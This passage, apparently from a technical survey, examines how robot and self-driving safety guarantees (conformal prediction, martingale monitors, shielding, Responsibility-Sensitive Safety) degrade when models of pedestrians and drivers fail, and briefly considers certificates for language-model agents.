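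The replayed people could not react to the quadcopter, and the method assumes that people don't. The experiments therefore show that the method adapts to missing information about goals and obstacles, but they include no shifts in behavior caused by interaction with the quadcopter. The forecast can widen only over motions the model includes. The modeled people either stand still or walk at about 1 m/s, so even β = 0 gives no probability to someone running.

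The paper's probabilistic safety certificate can also understate the risk of a collision. The planner is supposed to keep the probability of a collision along its whole path below 1%, but it checks only the riskiest single moment. If ten moments each carried an independent risk of 0.9%, the probability of a collision over all ten would be 8.6%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic and argue that frequent replanning reduces the danger.

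Later work extended the approach. *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated it with two robots and two people, and *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues) presented it in a journal article. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) gives an example of how much earlier a confidence estimate can reveal a conflict. A car approaches a junction at 21 m/s with the right of way, and another driver runs the stop sign. The learned model predicts that this driver will wait, because the cars around him are waiting. With the confidence estimate, the approaching car detects the conflict 47.8 m before the stop line and could stop at the line by braking at 4.6 m/s². Without the estimate, it detects the conflict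 at 5.83 m. Stopping at the line would then take almost 38 m/s², far beyond what brakes can do, and the cars collide.

The method used to be too slow for more than one or two people. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) simulates 8,192 possible futures for each person in parallel on a graphics processor, and reaches 125 forecasts per second for one person and 11 per second for five people in a real room with a robot.

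With several people present, the forecasts covered most of the free floor and the robot became too cautious. Lu and colleagues therefore made fast movements almost impossible in the forecast for anyone standing still. This frees space but also narrows the forecast just before a person may start walking. They report near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and model mismatch, and observed that people often changed their behaviour in response to the robot.

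### Betting against exchangeability

Conformal guarantees assume exchangeability, and a test martingale can detect when this assumption fails. The monitor starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each new prediction error. It computes the error's p-value, the share of errors so far that are at least as large. If the errors are exchangeable, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 (with random tie-breaking). The monitor bets by multiplying its capital by f(p), where f is a non-negative function that averages 1 over that range.

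The bet is fair, so the expected capital after it equals the capital before. *Testing exchangeability with martingale for change-point detection* (2018) defines a martingale by this property. The probability that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If the errors stay exchangeable, a monitor with an alarm threshold of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, however long it runs.

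*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) points out that standard change detectors need strong assumptions about the data before and after the change. A martingale requires only that the data be exchangeable before the change. In one test in *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), three martingales started rising sharply soon after the change and reached about 10⁷⁰. The martingale based on a neural network grew fastest when the change harmed that network's accuracy most, which is useful in a safety monitor.

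The capital takes time to grow. If it can at most double with each observation, it is at most 64 after six observations and 128 after seven. At ten observations a second, seven observations take 0.7 seconds, and at a closing speed of 5 m/s the robot and the pedestrian come 3.5 m closer in that time.

This is the best case, in which every observation wins the largest possible bet. A cautious bettor might multiply the capital by 1.8 for errors in the larger half and by 0.2 for errors in the smaller half. If 90% of errors fall in the larger half after the change, the capital takes about 13 observations on average to grow from 1 to 100. It may also have collapsed before the change, because this bet loses about 40% of the capital per observation on average with ordinary data. After ten seconds of such data, the monitor would need well over a hundred observations to recover.

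The usual remedy is to reset the capital to 1 whenever it falls below 1. A false alarm is then certain eventually, but with a threshold of 100 the average time until one is at least 100 observations, which could be as little as ten seconds. To guarantee an average of at least an hour, the engineer has to raise the threshold to 36,000. The capital then has to double 16 times to reach the threshold, which takes 1.6 seconds and 8 m of travel.

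More basically, errors a tenth of a second apart are not exchangeable even in normal traffic, because a pedestrian who is hard to predict now will probably still be hard to predict a moment later. The martingale would correctly detect this dependence and raise an alarm although nothing has changed. Using one score per encounter, as the conformal methods in the previous section do, avoids the problem. But then seven observations require seven encounters, so the alarm can protect pedestrians only from the eighth encounter onward.

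### Monitors for traffic prediction

Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, include the dependence in their description of normal errors. In three driving datasets, they found that a predictor's errors switch between a low and a high mode. The probability of switching at each step ranged from 0.15 for highway driving in a platoon to 0.91 in areas with many pedestrians.

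Their monitor divides the errors into blocks of 50 and measures the difference D between the distribution of consecutive pairs of errors in the block and that in normal data. It then updates a running total,

W = max(0, previous W + D − ζ),

and raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold b. The offset ζ is roughly the average D in normal operation, so W has no tendency to grow until something changes. Guo and Su prove that the delay grows at most in proportion to b, while the average time until a false alarm grows exponentially with b. The theorem requires ζ to be smaller than the value of D between the new and old distributions, so a sufficiently small change can go undetected indefinitely.

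Shifting recorded paths by about half a metre to test the monitor raised the predictor's average error from 1.17 to 2.89 m. In one comparison, the monitor's average delay in detecting the shift was 17.5 steps, against 26.9 for the next best method. At ten steps a second, that delay would be 1.75 seconds, during which a gap closing at 5 m/s would shrink by almost 9 m. The table gives the corresponding time until a false alarm as about 2, without a unit, so it is unclear how often the monitor raises false alarms when it detects shifts this quickly.

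The theorem may not cover this result. With separate blocks of 50, a change at the start of a block cannot trigger an alarm until the block ends, yet the reported delay is much shorter. The experiments probably used the overlapping windows that the paper mentions when discussing computing time. The step count also appears to omit a delay, because the full error of a five-second forecast is known only five seconds later. A monitor can use the errors of shorter forecasts, but those may still be small when the long forecast is already wrong.

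De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, train a network to predict the second half of a vehicle's observed path from the first half, so the monitor does not have to wait to see the vehicle's future path. The monitor's score is the size of the gradient of this prediction's loss at the network's last layer, which describes how strongly the network would have to change to fit what happened. Computing the score takes 3 to 4 milliseconds.

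De Vita and colleagues measure performance by the probability that their monitor scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene higher than a familiar one. Guessing would give 50%. On recordings from new cities and weather conditions, the figure was 71%, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier method. In a driving simulator, where they took the score one second before each collision, it was between 95.8 and 99.9%. The real recordings are the better guide to how well the monitor detects that a model no longer applies, because vehicles one second from a crash may already be moving abnormally. In a third data set, unfamiliar manoeuvres often scored lower than familiar ones, so an alarm for high scores would miss many of them. De Vita and colleagues attribute these low scores to training that had not converged.

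A monitor can warn of nearby danger without identifying which assumption failed. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) computes the states that surrounding vehicles may reach, estimates the risk of a collision, and tests the method on highway recordings and simulated cut-ins. But the forecasts depend on a learned model of acceleration, so an error in that model can also prevent this monitor from giving a warning.

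### False alarms and many agents

When violations are rare, most alarms are false. When Guo and Su set their monitor to catch 95% of shifted cases, it also flagged 24% of normal ones on highways and 39% in dense urban traffic. If one case in 1,000 is shifted, the highway monitor raises about 250 false alarms for each correct one. A vehicle that braked at every alarm would be useless and might cause rear-end collisions, and a human operator would probably stop responding to the alarms.

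The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of agents. If each of 20 agents has its own martingale with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 18% when the alarms are independent. The engineer can bring this back to 1% by raising each threshold from 100 to 2,000. A martingale then has to double 11 times instead of seven to reach the threshold, which delays the alarm by 0.4 seconds, or 2 m of travel at 5 m/s.

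Monitoring each agent separately may also misidentify which agent caused an error. If a cyclist swerves to avoid a pedestrian who has stepped into the road, the cyclist's prediction error may be larger than the pedestrian's, even though the pedestrian's behaviour caused it. If the cyclist swerves because of the robot, neither the cyclist nor the pedestrian caused the error. Guo and Su's monitor tracks one vehicle's errors at a time and cannot distinguish these cases.

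A joint test of all the agents takes their interactions into account, but an alarm then shows only that the joint model failed, not which part of it. ModelPlex makes the failure easier to locate, because engineers can check which part of the formula is false, and each part comes from a stated assumption about a particular agent or the robot itself. Joint testing also makes a search like ModelGuard's much harder. If each agent has three parameters and the search needs 20 neighbourhoods along each axis, one agent requires 8,000 neighbourhoods, while five agents, with 15 parameters, require about 3 × 10¹⁹.

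### Alarms before the margin is used up

A late alarm does no harm if the robot still has room to respond. Let M be the distance between the robot and the safety limit when the violation begins, v the closing speed, n the number of observations before the alarm, Δt the time between observations, τ the time from the alarm to the response, and a the braking deceleration. If the robot causes all of the closing speed and can brake to a stop, the alarm is early enough when

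v·(n·Δt + τ) + v²/(2a) ≤ M.

For the martingale that needs seven observations at 10 Hz, with τ = 0.2 seconds, a = 5 m/s² and a closing speed of 5 m/s, the left-hand side is 4.5 + 2.5 = 7 m. If only 5 m are available, the robot can drive at no more than 3.9 m/s, compared with 7.1 m/s if the alarm and response were instant.

The condition is easier to meet for a barrier filter that keeps measuring the gap, because only the part of the error beyond the assumed bound uses up its margin. In the earlier corridor example, with errors of 0.6 m/s instead of 0.3, the gap could eventually fall 0.3 m below the limit, but after 0.7 seconds it is at most 0.15 m below. An extra 0.15 m of distance therefore covers the delay, as long as the filter adopts the larger error bound as soon as the alarm comes.

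Both calculations need an upper limit on the delay, but most experiments report an average. If the average delay just satisfies the condition, many individual alarms will come too late. The average can also leave out failures that the monitor misses. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), which monitors robots controlled by vision-language models, averages detection time only over the failures the monitor detects.

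Some violations also begin when M is already too small. A pedestrian may stand at the kerb exactly as predicted, then step out 10 m in front of a car travelling at 10 m/s. A monitor has nothing to detect before she steps out. With the same brakes, the car needs 10 m to stop even if it brakes at once. One observation and the 0.2-second response use up 3 m before braking begins, so the car hits her at about 5.5 m/s even though the monitor raises the alarm at the first opportunity.

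## What protection remains after an assumption fails

Some guarantees vanish when an assumption fails, while others only weaken. A barrier filter's guarantee weakens gradually. If the model's error exceeds the assumed bound, the robot may come closer to the pedestrian than the limit allows, but only by an amount the engineer can calculate. Other methods still guarantee a probability of safety, an average level of safety over the long run, a safe stop, or only that the robot will not be to blame for a collision. These methods usually require the robot to move more slowly or leave more room.

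### Shifts of a limited size

Ordinary conformal prediction requires past and future prediction errors to come from the same process. Robust conformal prediction lets the two processes differ by a stated amount. *When Environments Shift* describes a version in which the engineer states a distance s by which any error may grow and a share ρ of cases that may change in any way. The engineer then enlarges the radius to cover an additional share ρ of the recorded errors, and adds s to the result.

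With 1,000 recordings and 10% permitted misses, the usual radius is the 901st smallest error. If s is 0.2 m and ρ is 5%, the robust radius is the 952nd smallest error plus 0.2 m. If the 901st error is 0.5 m and the 952nd is 0.7 m, the radius grows from 0.5 m to 0.9 m. Once ρ approaches 10%, no finite radius is large enough, because the arbitrary cases alone could use up all the permitted misses.

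If the real shift is larger than stated, the loss of coverage depends on which number was too low. If 10% of cases change arbitrarily instead of 5%, coverage is still at least about 85%. Underestimating s can be much worse. If most errors lie just below the radius before the shift and all of them grow by 0.3 m instead of 0.2 m, nearly every prediction could miss. Something similar happened in the simulation of naive recalibration, where almost all the pedestrians left the tube together.

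*When Environments Shift* tries to keep the radius small by tracking the cause of the shift. The planner observes a quantity such as traffic density. A diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples, generates prediction errors typical of that density, and the planner uses these errors to calibrate its radius. The robust correction then only has to cover the difference r between the generated and real errors. The score for each run is the largest scaled error over all moments and agents, so the guarantee covers every agent for the whole run.

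According to the paper, r cannot be known without prior knowledge, but there are two ways to estimate it. The first compares generated errors with a few real errors from the new conditions. The second, used when there are no real errors to compare, relies on data from the most similar known conditions and assumes that behaviour varies smoothly with traffic density.

The other estimate calculates r from how well the diffusion model removes noise from held-out data. This again requires a Lipschitz assumption, in this case a one-sided constant that holds for both the network's denoising function and the true one. The paper instead uses the steepest slope between sampled pairs of points, which can be too low, and measures it only for the network. The traffic-light proof of Chandra and colleagues makes a similar substitution. The calculation also bounds only the root-mean-square difference between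 the errors, whereas the correction in the experiments uses the largest difference. If 1% of errors grow by 1 m and the rest stay the same, the root-mean-square difference is 0.1 m and the largest is 1 m.

The tests used a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. Across ten environments, the obstacles' goals lay progressively further to the side. With the robust correction, the planner met its 90% target and had near-perfect safety in all ten. With a radius from a single original environment, it often violated the safety limit if it planned only once per run. Replanning at every step prevented many of these failures even where coverage had dropped, so lower coverage doesn't necessarily cause crashes. With 500 to 1,000 generated errors, each planning step took less than half a second, which may still be too slow because the simulated vehicle's time step was an eighth of a second.

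The safety theorem also assumes that the planner finds an admissible plan at every step, and a larger radius makes such a plan harder to find. The paper leaves to future work the shifts caused by other agents' reactions.

### Limiting the average excess

Conformal risk control limits the average size of an error instead of how often it exceeds a radius. In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026) use it to choose the margin λ in the rate condition. They measure the error in the predicted left-hand side of the condition in simulated encounters, and choose the smallest λ for which the error's excess over λ averages at most 0.01, after a correction for sample size.

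By Markov's inequality, a non-negative excess that averages 0.01 is greater than 1 with a probability of at most 1%, so a further margin of 1 gives a 99% guarantee for each time step. If the new situations differ from the calibration data, the average excess may be higher by β. With β = 0.02, the same margin guarantees only 97%. The guarantee weakens in proportion to the shift rather than disappearing at once. But according to the paper, β is difficult to compute in practice, so the engineer doesn't know how much of the guarantee is left.

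The remaining Lipschitz assumptions concern the barrier function and how the robot and the people move between measurements. They're fairly mild because the engineer chooses the barrier function, physical limits restrict motion over a tenth of a second, and no one's decisions have to vary smoothly with the situation. The theorem also requires a finite limit on the error in the rate condition.

However, the theorem doesn't clearly cover the filter used in the experiments. The published algorithm has no step that adds the further margin. In the head-on test, the commands are steering and acceleration, while the barrier function depends only on positions. Neither command affects how fast the positions are changing at that instant, so the rate condition as printed doesn't contain the commands. The simulations must have used another version of the condition, because changing the margin substantially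 changed the robot's behaviour.

The table shows the results of 100 head-on encounters and 500 runs in a crowd, as percentages of runs. A violation means the robot broke the safety constraint, with or without a collision.

| Setting and margin | Collision | Violation | Reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on, no margin for human uncertainty | 16.0 | 57.0 | 100.0 |
| Head-on, fixed margin | 0.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 |
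| Head-on, margin adjusted to the situation | 2.0 | 15.0 | 78.0 |
| Crowd, no margin for human uncertainty | 38.8 | 81.4 | 96.4 |
| Crowd, fixed margin | 10.2 | 49.0 | 31.6 |
| Crowd, margin adjusted to the situation | 3.0 | 53.2 | 84.8 |

The adjusted margin clearly helps, but a robot that collides in 3% of its trips through a crowd is not safe in the everyday sense. The guarantee also covers only single time steps, and a head-on run had 80.

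Gonzales and colleagues concede that their robot doesn't quite meet the 99% target and attribute the shortfall to the network that predicts the margin during operation. They also expect the method to perform worse under distribution shift, since the margins and the pedestrian model both come from offline data. The recordings used to build the pedestrian model contain no robots, so simulations with it can't establish how real people would react to the robot.

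### A long-run average

Adaptive conformal prediction works without any limit on the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the size of the region after every observation. They keep a working miss rate a, and use the radius that would have covered a share 1 − a of past errors. After each step,

a_next = a + γ·(target − miss),

where miss is 1 if the truth fell outside the region and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and the paper's step size of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers a by 0.0045 and enlarges the region. A hit raises a by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss. If a falls below zero, the region becomes infinite and cannot miss. This pushes the average back towards 10% whatever people do.

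The proof shows that after T steps, the average miss rate differs from the target by at most 181/T. At ten steps a second, this guarantees nothing for the first 20 seconds, and the bound takes half an hour to fall to one percentage point. If a starts at 0.1, there can be 23 misses in a row before the region becomes infinite.

Longer clusters can follow a quiet period. Suppose a pedestrian stands still for three minutes, and the predictor correctly forecasts that she will not move. Then she walks off, and every prediction is 0.3 m behind her. The radius comes from all the errors since she came into view.

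| Steps | Pedestrian | Misses | Working miss rate at the end | Average miss rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,800 | Stands still | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1,801 to 1,900 | Walks | 100 | 0.55 | 5.3% |
| 1,901 to 2,001 | Walks | 101 | 0.10 | 10.0% |

During the quiet period, the radius shrank to zero. The next 201 predictions, over 20 seconds, all missed her, yet the average miss rate is exactly on target. Calculating the radius from only the latest 100 errors would shorten this run of misses to about seven seconds. A larger step size also helps, but it makes the region swing between extremes. With γ = 0.05, three misses at the start make the region infinite for the next seven steps, which leaves a planner that must avoid the region with no allowed path.

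Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility, where coverage averaged over about two years stayed close to 90% even when the market changed. That average may well be what an investor needs, but it is the wrong measure for a robot that can hurt someone in a single second.

Researchers use adaptive conformal prediction in robotics because it needs few assumptions. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) tests it on a drone that avoids a flying frisbee. The paper is motivated partly by distribution shift that interaction causes, such as when a pedestrian stops because the robot has come too close. Its theorem gives an average guarantee for predictions one step ahead, but the planner also relies on predictions several steps ahead, whose errors become known only later.

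*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) speeds up the response to a shift but proves the same kind of guarantee, which covers only the long-run average. A stronger claim about short periods again requires a Lipschitz assumption. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), a follow-up by Gibbs and Candès, shows that coverage at a given moment is close to the target if coverage has a Lipschitz constant L with respect to the working miss rate. If that rate is off by 0.05 and L is 1, coverage is off by at most 5 percentage points. If L is 10 because the errors are bunched together, coverage could be off by 50 points.

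Controlling the average miss rate too tightly can do harm even when nothing has shifted. If an ideal region has exactly a 10% chance of a miss at every step, the number of misses in 10,000 steps will typically differ from 1,000 by about 30, and this variation grows with the square root of the number of steps. A rule that keeps the count much closer to 1,000 has to make regions too large after a run of misses and too small after a run of hits.

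In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove that a suitable algorithm can do about as well on unshifted data as ordinary conformal prediction if the permitted deviation in the miss count grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of steps. Any tighter limit worsens performance. The constant step size in the example keeps the deviation below a fixed number, which is among the tightest limits. A version of the theorem sets separate limits for too many and too few misses, and there only the looser limit determines the loss in performance. An engineer can therefore avoid the loss by limiting only excess misses, which is the sensible choice for safety.

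Certificates that update a model during operation may guarantee only the probability of safety computed from that model, which can differ from the real one. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for keeping a simulated car in its lane on a road whose grip is unknown. The method maintains a probability distribution over the grip, and the paper proves that the expected probability of staying safe, computed from that distribution, remains above a chosen level. If the distribution favours dry asphalt while the car is on ice, the computed probability can stay high while the real one is low.

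### Worst cases and the freezing robot

Worst-case reachability needs no model of behaviour. The planner computes every position a person could reach, given limits on speed and acceleration, and keeps the robot away from all of them. This guarantee holds even if people's habits change, as long as nobody exceeds the limits and the robot always has an admissible command.

In a crowd, the robot soon runs out of admissible commands. If people can run at 3 m/s, each of them could be anywhere within 6 m after two seconds, and the robot must stay at least 1 m beyond that. People standing 9 m apart on a square grid therefore rule out every position in the square, including the robot's current one. If their top speed is 1.5 m/s, a spacing of 5.5 m has the same effect.

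Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. In a dense enough crowd, the planner classifies every path as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours. They argued that better predictions of each person's individual motion would not solve the problem. Suppose a row of people walks towards the robot with gaps of 0.8 m between them, and the robot needs 1.2 m to pass. Even a perfect forecast of how they would walk without the robot there would show no gap wide enough for it.

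The proposed solution is to predict the paths of the robot and the people jointly. It starts with a separate Gaussian-process prediction for each of them, then multiplies the probability of every combination of paths by a factor that is small when two paths come close together. Combinations in which two neighbours each move 0.2 m aside become likely, and the robot can plan to go between them.

This again assumes that people will make room for the robot. They often do, and crowds at railway stations could hardly move otherwise. But if one of the two is looking at her phone and keeps walking straight, the gap is only 1 m wide when the robot arrives. The robot is then relying on the same kind of contract as the drone fleets, except that nobody trained the pedestrians to keep it. People may also become more or less willing to step aside once they learn that the robot always gives way or never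 does.

Another option is to keep the worst-case prediction but weaken the safety requirement. A robot that travels at 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² stops within half a second and 0.25 m. If the robot only has to be stationary before anyone touches it, the prediction has to cover just that half-second. Someone running at 3 m/s covers 1.5 m in that time, so the robot can keep moving until a person is 1.75 m away, ignoring delays. This lets the robot cross most rooms, but the guarantee doesn't rule out a person walking into it after it has stopped.

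### Fallback controllers

Stopping is also the usual fallback when an engineer doesn't trust the main controller. In model predictive shielding, a program checks each command before the robot carries it out. It simulates the command followed by the fallback controller, and approves the command only if the simulation safely reaches a state where the robot can stay safe indefinitely. Otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately, which it can do because the previous check established that it works from the robot's current state. This argument holds however bad the learned controller is.

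*MAMPS* (Zhang and Bastani, 2019) extended shielding to groups of robots and tested it in simulation. A safety check for a group has to simulate what the other agents do while one of them falls back. That is reasonable if all the agents run the same software. Among pedestrians, the check needs a model of how people respond to a robot that suddenly stops, so the safety mechanism again relies on an approximate model of other agents.

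An error in the robot's own model is equally damaging. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s and the check assumes that it can brake at 5 m/s². The check lets the car continue until it is 10 m from an obstacle. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it passes every check and still hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s.

There may also be no safe way to stop. A hovering drone eventually runs out of battery, a walking robot may fall if it halts mid-step, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind.

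*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) does not assume that a safe fallback always exists. The robot first plans a path through the crowd that avoids the prediction regions where possible, so planning does not fail when the regions are too large. It then separately checks the whole path against the regions. If the path fails, the robot checks a small library of alternatives, such as holding still, slowing down or braking while turning. If none passes, it brakes anyway and records that it had no certified action.

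Their theorem includes these records in the guarantee. The share of steps with too little clearance is at most

δ + r_T + B + N,

where δ is the target miss rate, B is the share of steps in which the robot failed to track someone, and N is the share without a certified action. The term r_T accounts for the adaptive method's slow start. If δ is 10%, B is 2% and N is 15%, the limit is 27% plus r_T.

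The resulting limit can be very loose. The term r_T shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With the relevant tuning constant set to 1, it is still 23 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 11 after a million. A smaller constant reduces it, but then fewer excess misses are enough to make the region infinite, which leaves no certifiable action. The guarantee is also likely to be weakest in the densest crowds, because Guo and colleagues combine the errors of all pedestrians into one radius, the square root of the sum of their squares. Nine people with errors of 0.2 m each produce a radius of 0.6 m around every one of them.

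Guo and colleagues report that their method balanced collisions, successful trips and efficiency better than other methods did, both in simulation and on a four-legged robot. The theorem allows so many violations that these tests are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

Other methods learn the fallback policy or when to switch to it. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) switches from a task policy to a learned safety policy when the predicted safety margin is too uncertain. The paper proves a bound on the long-run error rate but does not certify the safety policy, which is only expected to be safer than the task policy. The safety value can still be negative at individual steps, although the system may be able to recover.

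*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a fallback that takes over when a learned policy is likely to spill a bottle. Conformal prediction sets the takeover threshold from recorded spills, so the fallback should catch a chosen share of new spills if they are exchangeable with the recorded ones. The guarantee does not cover a policy that spills the bottle in a new way, so the fallback protects best against the kinds of spills already recorded.

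### What others may reasonably do

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduces Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which specifies what other road users may reasonably do and how the car must respond. The car has to be safe against all reasonable behaviour. If someone behaves unreasonably, the car may be in a crash, but it will not have caused it.

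For a car that follows another, RSS assumes that the front car may brake at up to B m/s² at any moment. The rear car may go on accelerating at up to a for its response time τ, and then brakes at b or harder. The smallest safe distance is

v_r·τ + ½·a·τ² + (v_r + a·τ)²/(2·b) − v_f²/(2·B),

or zero if the result is negative, where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front car.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with τ = 0.5 s, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 55.1 m to stop, while the front car needs 25 m. The required distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m, about the two-second gap that many drivers learn.

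If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², it stops within 20 m and the required distance rises to 45.4 m. A rear car that kept only 40.4 m would be 5 m short in the worst case and would hit the front car at 6.3 m/s. Under the rules, the front car's braking was unreasonable and the rear car was not at fault, but its passengers are still in a collision.

The worst case combines several pessimistic assumptions, so violating one does not always lead to a collision. For example, if the rear car keeps a steady speed during its response time and then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops with about 25 m to spare even though the front car exceeded its limit. The guarantee does not cover this extra protection.

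*Slow Down, Move Over* verifies RSS with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The proof is sound, but the guarantee can still fail if the numbers used in it are badly chosen. If a wet road reduces every car's braking by a quarter, the required distance grows from 40.4 to 50.4 m, so the car has to account for how slippery the road is. A cautious choice of B protects against hard braking, but it lengthens the gap, and other drivers may merge into it and force the car to slow down again.

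"Reasonable" behaviour is harder to define for pedestrians than for braking cars. Engineers can measure how hard cars can brake, but somebody has to decide whether it is reasonable for a pedestrian to step off the kerb two seconds before a car arrives, even though a few people in the truck experiment did the equivalent. If this counts as unreasonable under the rules, the car may drive past at normal speed and is not to blame if it hits someone who steps out. A theorem prover can't make this decision, which is about how to share risk between drivers and pedestrians.

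RSS is useful for settling liability, and a car that obeys it would probably avoid many common crashes, though only crash statistics could confirm that.

The table compares what each method still guarantees and at what cost.

| Method | Broken assumption | What still holds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter | The model's error stays within its bound | A limited intrusion, if the excess error is limited | More distance to compensate |
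| Robust conformal prediction | New errors follow the same distribution as old ones | The chosen coverage, if the shift is no larger than stated | Larger regions, and an estimate of the shift |
| Conformal risk control | New situations resemble the calibration data | A per-step probability that falls in proportion to the shift | Slower progress, with the loss of probability unknown |
| Adaptive conformal prediction | The distribution is stable, or shifts by a known amount | The average miss rate over a long time | Clusters of misses, and sometimes infinite regions |
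| Worst-case reachability | People behave as a learned model predicts | Separation, if motion limits hold and an admissible command exists | The robot may freeze |
| Shielding | The learned controller is safe | A safe stop, if one exists and the model behind the check is right | Frequent interruptions |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Other road users behave reasonably | The car is not at fault | Longer gaps, and collisions that others cause |

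## Certificates for AI agents and the proposal of guaranteed safe AI

Extending the certificates to language-model agents requires choosing a distance between states, because Lipschitz constants, error bounds and margins all depend on one. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads text, chooses an action such as sending a message or running a command, and then reads the result. Much of the agent's state is the text it has read so far, and there is no agreed way to measure how far apart two emails are, as there is for the pedestrian and the robot in the corridor.

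### Distances between texts

Suppose an agent obeys whichever instruction it receives, "Delete the backup after the transfer" or "Keep the backup after the transfer", and the outcome is 1 if the backup survives and 0 if it doesn't. Engineers usually measure the distance between texts with an embedding, a neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. If one embedding places the two instructions 0.1 apart, the slope between them is 10. If another places them 0.5 apart, the slope for the same agent is 2. If an embedding gave both instructions identical numbers, the agent would have no Lipschitz constant.

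Measuring distance by the number of changed words avoids having to choose an embedding and guarantees that a constant exists. Two different texts are at least one word apart, and the outcome changes by at most 1, so the constant is at most 1. But a constant of 1 allows any one-word change to reverse the outcome, so checking one instruction establishes nothing about its neighbours. The covering argument would then require checking every possible text, and a vocabulary of 1,000 words gives 10⁶⁰ possible messages of 20 words.

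Language models also usually pick their words partly at random, so the same instruction can lead to different actions. A proof then has to compare probabilities of actions instead of single actions, as with pedestrians at the kerb. It still needs a measure of distance between the texts that produce those actions.

### Loops that rewrite their own output

The simplest agent to analyse is a loop in which a model repeatedly transforms its own last output. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) treats such loops as dynamical systems whose state is a text. The paper notes that classical stability theorems assume conditions, such as Lipschitz bounds, that nobody can verify for prompt-driven text transformations, so it assumes none of them and only observes how the loops behave.

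Tacheny ran two loops of 50 steps each on an 8-billion-parameter model, starting from the same sentence about music. In one loop, Tacheny prompted the model to make the sentence slightly more fluent without changing its meaning. In the other, the prompt was to summarise the sentence and then completely negate its main idea. Tacheny measured similarity with an embedding adjusted to match human judgements, on a scale where 1 means identical. In the polishing loop, consecutive sentences had similarities of 0.82 to 0.95, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. In the negating loop, consecutive similarities were mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original was mostly below 0.2.

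The paper calls the first loop contractive. In mathematics, a contraction brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor at every step, which a single run can't demonstrate. Two people walking side by side may take small steps, but they never get closer to each other. A proper test would start the loop from many pairs of different sentences and measure whether each pair converges.

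Tacheny's classification depends only on which texts are more similar than others, so any rescaling of similarity that preserves this order leaves it unchanged. But such a rescaling can change a contraction factor. A step that halves the distance between two texts quarters the squared distance, so a certificate that uses the factor gives a different error limit depending on which distance is chosen.

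Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AOI*, make the assumption that Tacheny avoids. Their system repairs faults in computer infrastructure. An Observer agent plans the work, a read-only Probe gathers evidence, and an Executor changes the system. Because the logs are too long for the agents to read in full, a language model repeatedly compresses them. Bai and colleagues want to show that the record's drift stays bounded under repeated compression.

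They assume that there is an ideal record that compression leaves unchanged. Let D_t be the distance from the ideal record after t compressions. They also assume that

D_{t+1} ≤ a·D_t + e,

where a is a contraction factor between 0 and 1 and e is the error that the language model adds each time. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives

D_t ≤ aᵗ·D₀ + e·(1 − aᵗ)/(1 − a).

The first term shrinks to zero and the second approaches e/(1 − a), so the record eventually stays within about that distance of the ideal. The algebra is correct, and the sum is the same as the one for prediction errors over many steps, with a Lipschitz constant below 1. If e is 0.1, the limit is 0.2 for a = 0.5, 1 for a = 0.9 and 10 for a = 0.99.

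However, Bai and colleagues did not measure the contraction, and they report no values for a or e and no experiment that could supply them. They link a to the overlap between the successive stretches of log that the compressor reads, and assume an overlap of more than 50% so that a is below 1. Their implementation uses an overlap of exactly 50%, which does not meet this condition.

The experiments suggest that the compressor is useful. The system resolved 94.2% of simulated incidents, compared with 88.5% when Bai and colleagues removed the compressor. But incidents lasted only 22 minutes on average, and the system could perform this well even with *a* above 1 if each incident ended before the errors grew large.

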